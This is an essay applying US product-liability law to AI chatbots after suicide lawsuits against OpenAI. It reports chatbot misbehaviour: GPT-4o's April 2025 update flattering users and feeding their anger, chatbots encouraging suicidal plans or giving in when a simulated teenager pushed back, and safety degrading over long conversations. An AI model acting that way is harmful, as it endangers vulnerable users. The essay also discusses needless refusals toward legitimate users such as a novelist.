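They infer from a later OpenAI document that the company had tested GPT-4o mainly with single questions. They say the model scored 100% on a self-harm test of that kind but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several turns. If so, single-question testing hid a weakness in the sort of conversation Adam was having.

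The launch decision is easy to date and to attribute to particular people, but it came eleven months before Adam's death. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of the launch, each involving new post-training, so the version Adam used in spring 2025 was probably not the one that went through the shortened tests. Unlike a kettle, whose design is fixed when it leaves the factory, ChatGPT changes after release. A plaintiff therefore has to identify which version was defective, and perhaps show that a flaw in the original survived the updates.

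### The sycophancy update of April 2025

An update that OpenAI began rolling out on 24 April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users, feed their anger and urge them to act on impulse. In its 2 May account of what went wrong, OpenAI described in unusual detail how decisions at different layers combine.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and newer data. It had also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably favoured agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

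OpenAI's standard tests did not detect the model's sycophancy. The company had no launch test for it, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. Most test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable results and chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

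By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This is a company's account of its own mistake, and outsiders don't have the training data to check it. It weakens the Raines' description of the Model Spec as the source of the motivations behind everything ChatGPT does, since the written rule was against flattery and the model learned to flatter anyway. But it also helps them, because it shows that OpenAI identified its own choices about training and release as the cause of a pattern in the replies, and then undid that pattern.

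### The opacity argument

A developer could try to defeat all these claims by denying that a trained model has a design in the legal sense. The argument would go like this:

1. No engineer wrote a line of code that produces a given reply.
2. Developers can't fully explain or predict what their models write.
3. A design is something that a manufacturer specifies, so that a court can compare the plan with a safer one.
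4. A harmful reply therefore doesn't come from any design that a court could judge.

Engineers write the software that turns a chatbot's memory on by default, inserts the system prompt and determines what happens when a classifier gives a high score. Replies come from the trained model, and nobody writes code for a particular one. OpenAI has said that its models learn from data and that nobody explicitly programs their behaviour, so the Raines are speaking loosely when they say that OpenAI "programmed" ChatGPT to keep talking.

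Developers' ability to explain a chatbot's behavior is also limited. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, note that nobody can guarantee how a model will behave in a new situation. Some newer models write out their reasoning before they reply, but this gives developers only a partial explanation, because the text may omit some of what influenced the reply. Mock and colleagues examined this written reasoning for nine chatbots. When it mentioned a risk and included a plan for every step their criteria required, 14% of the replies failed, compared with 58% when it mentioned the risk but left out some of the steps.

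A design does not have to specify each result. Design-defect law concerns the choices a manufacturer made and the dangers it could have foreseen. If one kettle seal in fifty cracks, a court can ask why the manufacturer kept using that seal, even if no chemist can explain exactly why the rubber fails. Similarly, OpenAI did not need a complete theory of sycophancy to reverse its April update. Mock and colleagues also reduced failures by adding a paragraph of instructions, without knowing what happened inside any of the 18 models.

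A model's opacity can even count against its developer. A company that can't predict a model's behaviour by inspecting it has more reason to test it in realistic conditions, and a court can judge the decision to release it without those tests. OpenAI would struggle to argue that conversations about suicide were unforeseeable, since its own launch tests included questions on the subject.

The argument has more force when a plaintiff's only evidence is a single strange reply. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous answer that nobody can reproduce, no reasonable test would have found, and no known change in training would have made less likely. The plaintiff can show that the product did something harmful, but she can't identify the design decision she is challenging. Most of the Raine allegations differ because they describe a pattern that lasted for months.

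### Is a rare bad reply a manufacturing defect?

Suppose a chatbot handles a certain kind of dangerous request properly 1,999 times out of 2,000 and gives harmful help once. The bad reply is a little like a manufacturing defect, such as a missing screw in a kettle, because the company did not intend it. OpenAI similarly says that its Model Spec helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and that it treats training that teaches the wrong behaviour as a serious bug.

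If OpenAI's Model Spec is the intended design, a plaintiff could argue that every reply that breaks it is a manufacturing defect. She would then not have to prove that a safer design existed. The main objection is that OpenAI presents the document partly as a target and says its models do not fully meet it.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that the kettle with the missing screw differs from the other kettles, while everyone using a given version of ChatGPT gets replies from the same trained model. A better comparison is a line of kettles in which every thermostat sticks once in 2,000 boils. An owner who gets burned is unlucky, but her kettle is the same as everyone else's. Her lawyer would argue that the manufacturer should have used a better thermostat, which is a claim about design.

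The April update conflicted with the Model Spec, but it also fits the category of design defect better than manufacturing defect, because OpenAI chose the reward signals and gave the result to everybody. A chatbot could still have a manufacturing defect if, for example, a fault on some servers switched off the classifiers for one group of users. The Raines refer at one point to the defective "model or unit", but don't allege a defect of that kind.

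### Treating the defect as a rate

If a chatbot's defect is a tendency to fail, a rate is the natural way to describe it. If each reply has a chance *p* of being harmful and replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At a failure rate of 0.5% per reply, a user who receives 200 replies has a 63% chance of at least one failure. If the company cuts the rate to 0.05%, the chance falls to 9.5%. Heavy use raises the chance again. The Raines say that Adam was sending 300 messages a day in April. At that pace, even a rate of 0.05% gives a 65% chance of at least one failure within a week. This calculation assumes that every message carries the same risk, but most messages are harmless.

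The formula also holds only if one bad reply doesn't make the next more likely, and evidence on long conversations suggests that it does. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as an exchange grows longer. Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated 810 conversations between vulnerable users and nine chatbots, and the chatbots' behaviour became more worrying as the conversations went on. When the researchers replaced the first seriously worrying reply with a safer one, the chatbot's later replies improved, and the effect was still visible five exchanges later. The effect was modest, about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and the simulated users were trying to provoke failures.

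User pressure also affects safety. Mock and colleagues found that, without the added prompt, failures on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points when a simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test that counts violations of design requirements, cites earlier research in which most human-like behaviours appeared only after several turns. This is a problem for the many safeguards that check one message at a time. All the companies discussed in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) have at least that kind of filter.

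Short tests can badly underestimate the risk of failure in a long conversation. Suppose a chatbot's failure rate is 0.05% per reply for the first 100 replies and 1% per reply for the next 100. A company that tested only the first 100 would predict a 9.5% chance of at least one failure over all 200 replies, when the true chance would be 65%.

Failures also cluster, which can lower the share of conversations that contain at least one. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models on 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they planned to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% on the first turn, 63.0% on the second and 53.1% on the third. If those failures had been independent, about 87% of the conversations would have contained at least one, but only 71.6% did, partly because some models and some kinds of question produced far more failures than others.

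When failures cluster in a small group of users, a low average failure rate can hide great danger to that group. Suppose a tenth of users face a 5% failure rate per reply and everyone else faces none. The average is 0.5%. If every user faced that average rate, about 63% would see at least one failure over 200 replies. With clustering, only about 10% would, but each user in the affected group would almost certainly see a failure, and would see ten on average. If these are also the users in crisis, the average is little help in judging whether the design is safe for them.

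Counting bad replies can miss some harms. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) used a mathematical model of a user who updates her beliefs rationally over 100 rounds of conversation. Any amount of sycophancy in the chatbot made her more likely to end up confident in something false. The model's settings were partly arbitrary, and real people are not ideal reasoners. But in such a case the harm comes from many replies together, each of which a reviewer might find acceptable.

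OpenAI already describes its safety work in terms of rates. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it reported that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But it also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people a week, and mishandling 1% of their conversations would affect about 10,000 of them.

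These figures also depend on what counts as a failure. When OpenAI asked clinicians to grade replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

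## The two tests of a defective design: consumer expectations and risk against benefit

No kettle or car is perfectly safe, so a chatbot's failure rate can't by itself make its design defective. Jurors also need a standard for how safe the design should have been, and American courts use two, the consumer expectations test and the risk-utility test. States disagree about when each test applies and which side must prove what. California's rules matter most for now because the coordinated ChatGPT cases are there. Florida's rules governed Garcia and could govern Joshi.

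### California's rule and who has to prove it

California's version of both tests comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. Coworkers shouted at him to jump, and a falling piece of lumber hit him as he scrambled away. His experts said the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts replied that the arms would have turned it into a crane and that a seat belt would have slowed an operator's escape. The jury sided with the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge had defined a defect too narrowly. It held that a plaintiff can prove a defective design in either of two ways:

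- **Consumer expectations:** The plaintiff proves that the product "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use.
- **Risk-utility, which California courts call risk-benefit:** The plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then fails to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its inherent dangers.

A design therefore has to pass both tests. In a lawsuit over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank caught fire in a rear-end collision, Ford complained that the jury had heard only about consumer expectations. An appeals court replied that adding the risk-benefit test would have hurt Ford by giving the plaintiff a second way to win.

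The risk-benefit test is unusual because the manufacturer has the burden of proof. In most civil claims, the plaintiff loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under Barker, the manufacturer loses if the evidence on risks and benefits is evenly balanced, once the plaintiff has made an initial showing that the design caused her injury. The court reasoned that the manufacturer knows far more about the feasibility and cost of other designs. In the San Francisco cases, OpenAI would have to justify its rule for handling messages with high self-harm scores if the family made an initial showing that the rule caused the death.

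Barker also allows jurors to use hindsight, because they are judging the product and not the company's conduct. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged the weakness of its safety training in long conversations. A California jury could count that weakness against the version Adam Raine used in the spring, whether or not OpenAI knew about it then.

### When jurors can rely on ordinary expectations

Plaintiffs have a good reason to prefer the consumer expectations test: when it applies, the manufacturer can't defend itself by calling experts to explain why the design was a sensible compromise. The Supreme Court of California limited the test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994) because it rules out this defense.

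Terri Soule's ankles broke when another car hit her Camaro and the Camaro's front wheel smashed into the floor beneath her feet. She blamed a weak weld and the design of the frame. The court said the jury should not have been instructed on the consumer expectations test, because ordinary drivers don't know how a wheel bracket should behave in an angled collision. The test applies only when "the everyday experience of the product's users" is enough to show that the design violated minimum safety assumptions. For example, drivers expect a car not to explode while idling at a stoplight. Soule still kept her $1.65 million award, because both sides had tried the case as a technical dispute about risks and benefits.

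General Motors wanted to exclude complex products from the consumer expectations test, but the court refused. A car is complex, but people don't need an engineer to tell them that it shouldn't explode at a red light. By the same reasoning, a language model's complexity shouldn't rule out the test if the failure is obvious enough.

A more recent California Court of Appeal decision, *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026), shows how demanding the state's courts can be. Mallory Harcourt had left her key fob in her four-day-old Tesla. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into drive and hit her, fracturing her leg and pelvis. She was eight and a half months pregnant. Her lawyers relied only on the consumer expectations test, arguing that nobody expects a toddler to be able to start a car.

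The judges accepted that this might be true but ruled against her. They said the test applies to a familiar safety feature in a familiar setting, such as a grab bar on a bus, or to an extreme malfunction, such as the exploding car. A toddler completing several steps in an unusual car with an optional PIN lock fit neither situation. Surprise was not enough, because almost everyone hurt by a product is surprised. Harcourt had given up the risk-benefit test before trial, so she had no other way to prove a defect, and her case ended.

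OpenAI could use Harcourt to argue that ordinary people have no settled expectations about classifiers, memory or a model's training. The families could answer that their cases don't involve bizarre misuse. Talking to a chatbot about personal troubles is a foreseeable use, and OpenAI has tested for it.

### Florida's version

Florida's Supreme Court has been more favorable to the consumer expectations test. William Aubin supervised a building site in the 1970s, where he breathed dust from drywall products that contained asbestos. He later developed an incurable cancer. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2015), the court restored a $6.6 million judgment against the company that had supplied the asbestos. An appeals court had overturned the judgment by following the Restatement (Third), which uses the risk-utility test and generally requires proof of a reasonable alternative design.

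The Florida Supreme Court rejected that requirement and kept consumer expectations central to Florida law, reasoning that manufacturers create those expectations when they promote a product. But it did not rule out weighing a design's risks against its benefits. Florida's standard jury instructions let a plaintiff win under either test, and a manufacturer may argue that its design's benefits outweighed its risks. Aubin did not shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer, as Barker did, so a Florida plaintiff who relies on the risk-utility test will probably have to show that the risks were greater.

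Florida law may also be closer to California's than it appears from Aubin. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2020), the trial judge in a later case about a complex medical device granted the manufacturer's request to instruct the jury only on risk-utility, and a Florida appeals court allowed the instruction. OpenAI could ask for the same instruction in the Joshi case by arguing that a language model is at least as hard for jurors to judge as that device.

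### A teenager, a patient and a novelist

What an ordinary user expects of a chatbot depends heavily on what she is using it for.

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot every night that he wants to die. If it encourages him or explains a method, his family can argue that this is like a car exploding at a stoplight, a failure that jurors can recognize without an expert. The argument is harder if the chatbot replies kindly, gives him a helpline number and keeps talking. The family may say that it should have ended the conversation or told his parents, but ordinary users probably don't agree on whether it should do either. A court following Harcourt would probably judge that claim under the risk-benefit test.

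Jurors may also know less than teenagers do about how teenagers use chatbots. UnHerd (2025) cites a national survey by Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, in which 72% of teenagers had tried AI companions and about a third had used them for social interaction or relationships. In a footnote to Soule, the court said experts might testify about what a product's actual users expect if those users are a limited group whose experience most jurors don't share. Plaintiffs could try to use that exception to introduce surveys of teenagers. OpenAI could reply that the exception was meant for specialised products and that ChatGPT is one of the most widely used products in the world.

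Adults who ask a chatbot about medication have clearer expectations about gross errors than about subtle ones. If a chatbot recommends ten times the maximum dose of a common painkiller, jurors can probably recognise the failure from everyday experience. That experience is less likely to help them judge an error about a rare interaction between two prescription drugs. California courts have refused to apply the consumer expectations test to a drug's rare side effect, because consumers know little about how drugs work. Even if a patient challenges the chatbot's advice rather than the drug, jurors would still have to know how accurate such advice could be made. The Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT for delaying his treatment would face this problem if the advice was a mistake that a competent doctor might also have made.

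A novelist who asks a chatbot for help with a scene about a character's suicide expects it to write the scene. If it lectures her or shows her a helpline instead, that is a false refusal, but she has no injury and so no product liability claim. Courts will therefore hear about the expectations of injured users much more often than about hers. General Motors similarly argued in Soule that the consumer expectations test lets jurors focus on one injured person and forget that a design has to serve everybody.

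The court thought that confining the test to minimum expectations would solve the problem, and for some chatbot failures it does. The novelist loses nothing if the chatbot never encourages a real user to kill himself, though it would be much less useful to her if it refused to discuss suicide at all. But someone in crisis can also say he is writing a novel. The chatbot may then receive the same words from both users, and no single reply would meet both users' ordinary expectations.

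### What disclaimers and marketing change

ChatGPT's interface displays a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. This could weaken a consumer expectations claim about wrong medical information, since the notice covers that kind of error. It would matter much less to a claim that the chatbot encouraged suicide, because users would be unlikely to read "mistakes" as including that.

A disclaimer also can't defeat a risk-benefit claim merely by lowering expectations. In Barker, the court refused to let a product's bad reputation protect its manufacturer. It cited an earlier case about a power mower with an unguarded hole that any buyer could see. The mower could still be defective, because an obvious danger may be cheap to remove. OpenAI would have to show that its disclaimer made users more careful, or that the chatbot's benefits outweighed the remaining danger.

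Public knowledge can have the same effect as a disclaimer. In a 1985 California case, a woman had developed toxic shock syndrome from using tampons before most people had heard of the risk. The court said she had every right to expect that such an ordinary product would not make her gravely ill. The adults who say ChatGPT fed their delusions in 2025 could make the same argument. Someone who develops delusions in 2027, after two years of news stories about the lawsuits, may find that argument harder to make. The Supreme Court of Florida noted that manufacturers themselves have sometimes asked for the consumer expectations test in cases about tobacco and other well-known dangers.

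Marketing can raise consumers' expectations. Under Aubin's reasoning, a company that sells a version of its chatbot for teenagers invites parents to think it is suitable for them. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The safety assurances that the state attorneys general call deceptive could also be evidence of what an ordinary parent expected. But the marketing must predate the injury, so the families of people who died in early 2025 cannot rely on the marketing of the teenage version.

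Parental alerts show how a safety feature can create a new expectation. Before any company offered them, few parents would have expected a chatbot to contact them. Once a company promises alerts, an alert that never arrives starts to look like an airbag that doesn't open, and some California courts have applied the consumer expectations test to airbags. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of such a failure. A company could avoid a claim based on that expectation by never offering alerts, but it might then have to defend their absence under the risk-benefit test.

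### The risk-utility factors and the Hand formula

The idea behind the risk-utility test is older than modern product liability. In 1947 Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless in leaving a barge unattended in New York Harbor. He suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss.

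Suppose one kettle in 100,000 causes a burn costing $500,000. The expected loss is $5 per kettle. If a locking lid costs $2 and prevents every burn, the manufacturer should fit it. If the lid prevents only 30% of burns, it saves $1.50 per kettle and is not worth fitting. So *P* has to be the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of an accident, not the whole probability.

Hand was writing about negligence, whereas jurors applying Barker judge the product with hindsight. The weighing is similar, though. The court listed five factors that jurors may consider, and they correspond roughly to the terms of Hand's formula:

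| Factor in Barker | Hand's term | Example: stepping in when a user seems suicidal |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the danger | *L* | The user's death |
| Likelihood of the danger | *P* | How often users come to harm that an intervention would have prevented |
| Feasibility of a safer design | Whether the precaution exists | Whether software can recognise a crisis and respond usefully |
| Financial cost | *B* | Running the software and paying human reviewers |
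| Adverse consequences for the product and the consumer | *B* | False refusals, loss of privacy, loss of a conversation that was helping |

The list is not exhaustive, and the court did not say how much weight each factor should carry. States disagree on whether a plaintiff must also prove a specific alternative design.

Most of the burden of improving a kettle is the price of the better part, but much of the burden of a crisis detector falls on users who are not in crisis, whose conversations it interrupts by mistake. Estimating that burden requires knowing how many users are in crisis and how often the detector wrongly flags the rest.

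### How many flagged users are really at risk

The first number can come from OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It warned that these figures could change materially as its methods improved. The figures are also based on what people write, not what they later do. Most of these users will not die by suicide, and some people in danger never mention it.

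Out of a million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500. Those rates are only for illustration, but they would be good for a test of this kind. The table compares that detector with one that makes a tenth as many false alarms:

| Per million weekly users | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 1,425 | 1,425 |
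| At risk and missed | 75 | 75 |
| Not at risk but flagged | 9,985 | About 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12.5% | 59% |

The first detector classifies 99% of ordinary users correctly, but only one in eight of its flags is correct because ordinary users outnumber those at risk by more than 600 to one. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its task to testing for a rare disease, and says it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the dangerous conversations. For nine flags in ten to be correct, a detector that catches 95% of those at risk could wrongly flag only about 160 ordinary users per million.

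A company can't simply choose the better column, because making the same software stricter usually reduces false alarms but misses more people in danger. For example, a stricter setting might wrongly flag only 0.1% of ordinary users but catch only 70% of those at risk. It would miss 450 at-risk people per million users instead of 75, and about half of its flags would be correct.

False alarms also accumulate. If the 1% error fell on a random group of users each week, about 41% of ordinary users would be wrongly flagged at least once a year. At a 0.1% error rate, about 5% would. In reality, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime writers, nurses and psychology students.

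A jury could ask why the company didn't wait for a second flag. If the two errors were independent, requiring two flags would still catch about 1,354 of the 1,500 people at risk but would wrongly flag only about 100 others, so 93% of the users flagged twice would be at risk. The errors are not fully independent, because a novelist's second chapter may look as alarming as her first. Still, a long series of flags is usually much better evidence than one. A high rate of false alarms from single messages would be a weak excuse for doing nothing after the hundreds of flags the Raines allege.

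### Showing a helpline or ending the conversation

The same detector can justify one response and not another. Let *g* be the average benefit to a correctly flagged user and *c* the average cost to a wrongly flagged one. With the less accurate detector, stepping in does more good than harm if

1,425 × *g* > 9,985 × *c*

which means that *g* must be about seven times *c*. With the more accurate detector, it only has to be about 0.7 times *c*. This leaves out the cost of running the software, which should be small per user if no human reads the messages.

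Showing a helpline number easily passes the risk-benefit test. A wrongly flagged user spends a few seconds reading a message she doesn't need. Even if only one in 1,000 correctly flagged users called and got real help, the message would help one or two people a week per million users and cause about 10,000 brief annoyances. The benefit is uncertain, but the message is worth showing unless that benefit is extremely small. Platformer points out that users can easily ignore such messages, and reports that OpenAI was exploring ways to connect people directly with experts or an emergency contact.

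OpenAI accepts this part of the argument. It says it trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to 988, the US crisis line, or to an equivalent elsewhere. The remaining dispute is likely to be about how reliably chatbots do this. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. If a chatbot has already recognised the danger, its maker can't excuse a missing referral by saying that distress is hard to detect.

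Ending the conversation is much harder to justify. A wrongly flagged user loses whatever she was working on, so *c* is higher. More importantly, *g* may be negative. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Cutting off someone like her could remove the only place they discuss those thoughts. If ending conversations makes people in crisis worse off on average, a more accurate detector doesn't help, because even its correct flags do harm.

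But her death also shows that continuing the conversation can fail. When a chatbot has begun to encourage a user's plans, ending the conversation may be better than any reply it is likely to give. The value of *g* therefore depends on how the chatbot would behave if the conversation continued, and a company with a less reliable model has a stronger reason to end it.

Some designs fall between these extremes. A chatbot can refuse to discuss methods while continuing to talk, or use warning signs from earlier in a conversation to interpret an ambiguous request later. OpenAI says it tested a version of the second approach, giving the model summaries of safety-related context. In its internal tests, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. If that is right, *c* is close to zero, and OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it left this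 feature out of earlier versions for the sake of ordinary users.

The drawback of human review is the number of staff it requires. Applied to ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users of August 2025, the less accurate detector would produce about eight million flags a week. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than 16,000 full-time reviewers, compared with about 3,500 for the more accurate detector. OpenAI sends conversations to human reviewers when a user seems to be planning to harm someone else. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. Under Barker, the expense of hiring more reviewers is a legitimate factor, but OpenAI would have to prove that it outweighed the lives they could save.

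### Small benefits to many people and grave harm to a few

These calculations treat benefits and drawbacks as amounts that jurors can add up. Suppose 9,985 people each lose ten minutes because their conversations are wrongly ended. Together they lose about 69 days. If jurors simply added up inconvenience, it would outweigh a death once enough users were affected. Many people would reject that conclusion, and Barker doesn't require jurors to accept it, but it also doesn't give them a method for comparing inconvenience with death.

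The benefits aren't always trivial, however. Someone who calms down after talking to a chatbot and survives will never appear in court as a plaintiff. OpenAI would have to use statistics to prove that such people exist, while the family suing can describe a particular child. This could lead jurors to undervalue a design that saves more people than it harms. But OpenAI, unlike the family, has the records needed to look for those people.

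The burden of proof could decide a case with evidence this uncertain. Even the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI often disagreed. If jurors in San Francisco heard equally convincing experts for and against ending a conversation, under Barker they would have to find the design defective. A Florida jury hearing the same experts would probably have to find for OpenAI on risk-utility, though the family could still rely on consumer expectations.

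### Is one feature on trial, or the whole model?

The result also depends on whether jurors judge the whole product or one design choice. If they judge ChatGPT as a whole, almost no injury would outweigh its benefits, which include helping hundreds of millions of people with homework, programming and letters. Those benefits don't count if jurors judge only OpenAI's rule for handling flagged messages, because ChatGPT could provide them under a different rule.

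Past cases favour the narrower approach. The experts in Barker argued about stabilising arms and seat belts, not the usefulness of loaders in general, and those in Soule argued about a car's bracket and frame. Two of Barker's factors, the cost and the drawbacks of an improved design, also require comparing the product with a changed version of it.

The narrower approach still has to account for how a change would affect the rest of the product. In an earlier case about a car's fuel tank, the judges recognised that moving the tank might have prevented one fire while creating a greater danger in more common accidents. This is a bigger problem for a trained model, because no separate part of it produces flattery. Training that makes a chatbot less agreeable might also make it colder to a user who needs sympathy. A fair comparison would include that loss, but not the value of everything else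 the chatbot does.

Jurors who evaluate features one by one can also be too generous to the company. They might approve every change in OpenAI's April 2025 update, even though OpenAI believes the changes together made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

Plaintiffs will probably challenge both individual features and their combined effect. Jurors may not have to say which argument convinced them. The jury in Soule found that the Camaro had a defect but didn't specify what it was. A similar verdict against OpenAI would compensate the family, but the company wouldn't learn from it whether to change the model's training, its memory or its handling of flagged messages.

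## Reasonable alternative designs

The families suing OpenAI need to identify a way of training or running ChatGPT that would have been safer and still produced a useful chatbot, much as someone who says a kettle's lid was unsafe can point to a better lid. In some states, a design claim fails without proof of such an alternative. Other states don't require this proof, but jurors will probably want to know what the company should have done instead.

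### What section 2(b) requires

The best-known version of the requirement is section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), which the Supreme Court of Florida quoted in Aubin before rejecting it. Under that section, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or prevented "the foreseeable risks of harm" and "the omission of the alternative design renders the product not reasonably safe".

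The alternative design must have been available when the company sold or distributed the product, though it need not have been on the market. Under the Restatement's commentary, a qualified expert can testify about an alternative without having built a prototype, which helps families who could never afford to train a language model. The relevant date is harder to fix for a chatbot than for a product sold once, such as a kettle, because OpenAI supplies ChatGPT again with every message. A court that used GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 would disregard what developers learned over the following year, while a court that used the day of the conversation would expect OpenAI to have kept up with what developers had learned by then.

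The alternative must also have reduced a foreseeable risk, but it need not have eliminated it. A lid that prevents only a third of burns still reduces the risk. The Florida judges objected to the word "foreseeable" because it brings the company's knowledge back into a claim that is supposed to be about the product. California's Barker test, by contrast, lets jurors use hindsight.

The alternative design's cost and any loss of usefulness must have been acceptable. The factors quoted in Aubin also include the product's warnings and the expectations its marketing created.

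Finally, the alternative must not have introduced a danger as bad as the one it removed. According to the commentary, preventing this plaintiff's injury isn't enough if the change would have injured other people. A chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide might spare one user a harmful reply but leave another alone in a crisis.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) raises the possibility that this analysis won't work for language models, because nobody can link a given output to a specific piece of programming. But section 2(b) doesn't require proof of how the danger arises inside the product. If two versions of a chatbot receive the same thousand messages from people in distress and one gives far fewer dangerous replies, an expert can show that a safer design existed without explaining how either model works internally. The models' opacity does make it harder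 to predict a change's other effects, and so to prove that its drawbacks were acceptable.

### Where a plaintiff has to prove an alternative

Section 82.005 of the Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* requires a plaintiff who alleges a design defect to prove that there was a "safer alternative design". The plaintiff must show that this design would in reasonable probability have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk "without substantially impairing the product's utility". The design must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the company's control, using knowledge that existed or was reasonably achievable.

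A plaintiff can't avoid the rule by pleading negligence, because the chapter defines a products liability action to include negligence and any other theory of recovery for a defective product. The rule's reference to control fits ChatGPT badly, because the model stays on computers that OpenAI runs or rents. A Texas plaintiff could argue that the model had never left OpenAI's control and that the company should have used whatever safer design was feasible on the day of the harm.

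This could matter even in San Francisco, because OpenAI could argue that Texas law governs the claims brought by Zane Shamblin's parents. They sued in Los Angeles, but Shamblin lived in Texas.

Courts and scholars disagree about how common the requirement is. The Restatement's drafters thought most states had it, and they included Florida based on a negligence case. A 1996 survey that the Florida judges relied on found that only eight states had the requirement, three by case law and five by statute. That count is out of date. Aubin relies on a 2001 decision in which Wisconsin's highest court refused to adopt section 2(b), but Wisconsin's legislature has since enacted a very similar rule.

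The Wisconsin judges objected that section 2(b) makes strict liability, which was meant to make things easier for injured people, harder to prove than negligence. Pennsylvania's supreme court worried that a company selling something entirely new might escape liability because no alternative yet existed. The lack of alternatives would have been a serious obstacle for chatbot plaintiffs in 2022, but it is a smaller one now that many companies sell chatbots.

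| Law | Must the plaintiff prove a safer design? | What a safer design does in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2(b) | Yes, with narrow exceptions | It is part of the definition of a defect |
| Texas | Yes, by statute | Without it the design claim fails |
| California, consumer expectations | No | It is not part of the test |
| California, risk-benefit | No | Its feasibility, cost and drawbacks are factors, and the manufacturer has the burden of proof |
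| Florida | No | Either side may offer evidence about it |

Most of the chatbot cases are in California. A family there can use both tests. The official commentary in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2003), one of the state's standard jury instructions, directs judges to make clear that the tests are alternatives. Under the risk-benefit test, OpenAI would have to persuade jurors that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks. If the family proposed no alternative design, OpenAI could choose which ones to discuss and would naturally pick the least practical.

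Negligence is harder to prove without an alternative design. According to Justia's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*, jurors weigh the likelihood and gravity of harm against "the burden of the precaution which would be effective to avoid the harm", which is hard to do if nobody has described the precaution. If the San Francisco judge dismisses strict liability and leaves only negligence, the families will depend more on their proposed alternatives.

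Under Aubin v. Union Carbide, a plaintiff in Florida may show that a safer design was feasible, and the company may show that none was, but the plaintiff doesn't have to offer an alternative. William Aubin kept his judgment although he offered no alternative to Union Carbide's asbestos. The jury instruction in a later medical-device case, covered by Faegre Drinker, left out consumer expectations but still didn't require an alternative design. The jury had to decide only whether the design's risk outweighed its benefit.

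### Changing how a chatbot responds to a crisis

Several of the safer designs that plaintiffs could propose for ChatGPT concern users who are thinking about suicide. Displaying a helpline number is easy to defend because it has few drawbacks, while ending the conversation can do harm. Plaintiffs would probably do better to propose a design between these two, in which the chatbot refuses to discuss suicide methods, gives the helpline number and keeps talking.

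Instructions alone can get a chatbot part of the way to this. The safety prompt that Mock and colleagues tested made every chatbot in their study safer at almost no expense, which is most of what section 2(b) requires. Any developer could have written a similar paragraph in 2024. But even with the prompt, the chatbots failed so often on indirect signs of suicide risk that it would have been an unreliable safeguard for a teenager who only hinted at suicidal thoughts. Adam Raine was more explicit if, as his parents allege, OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages.

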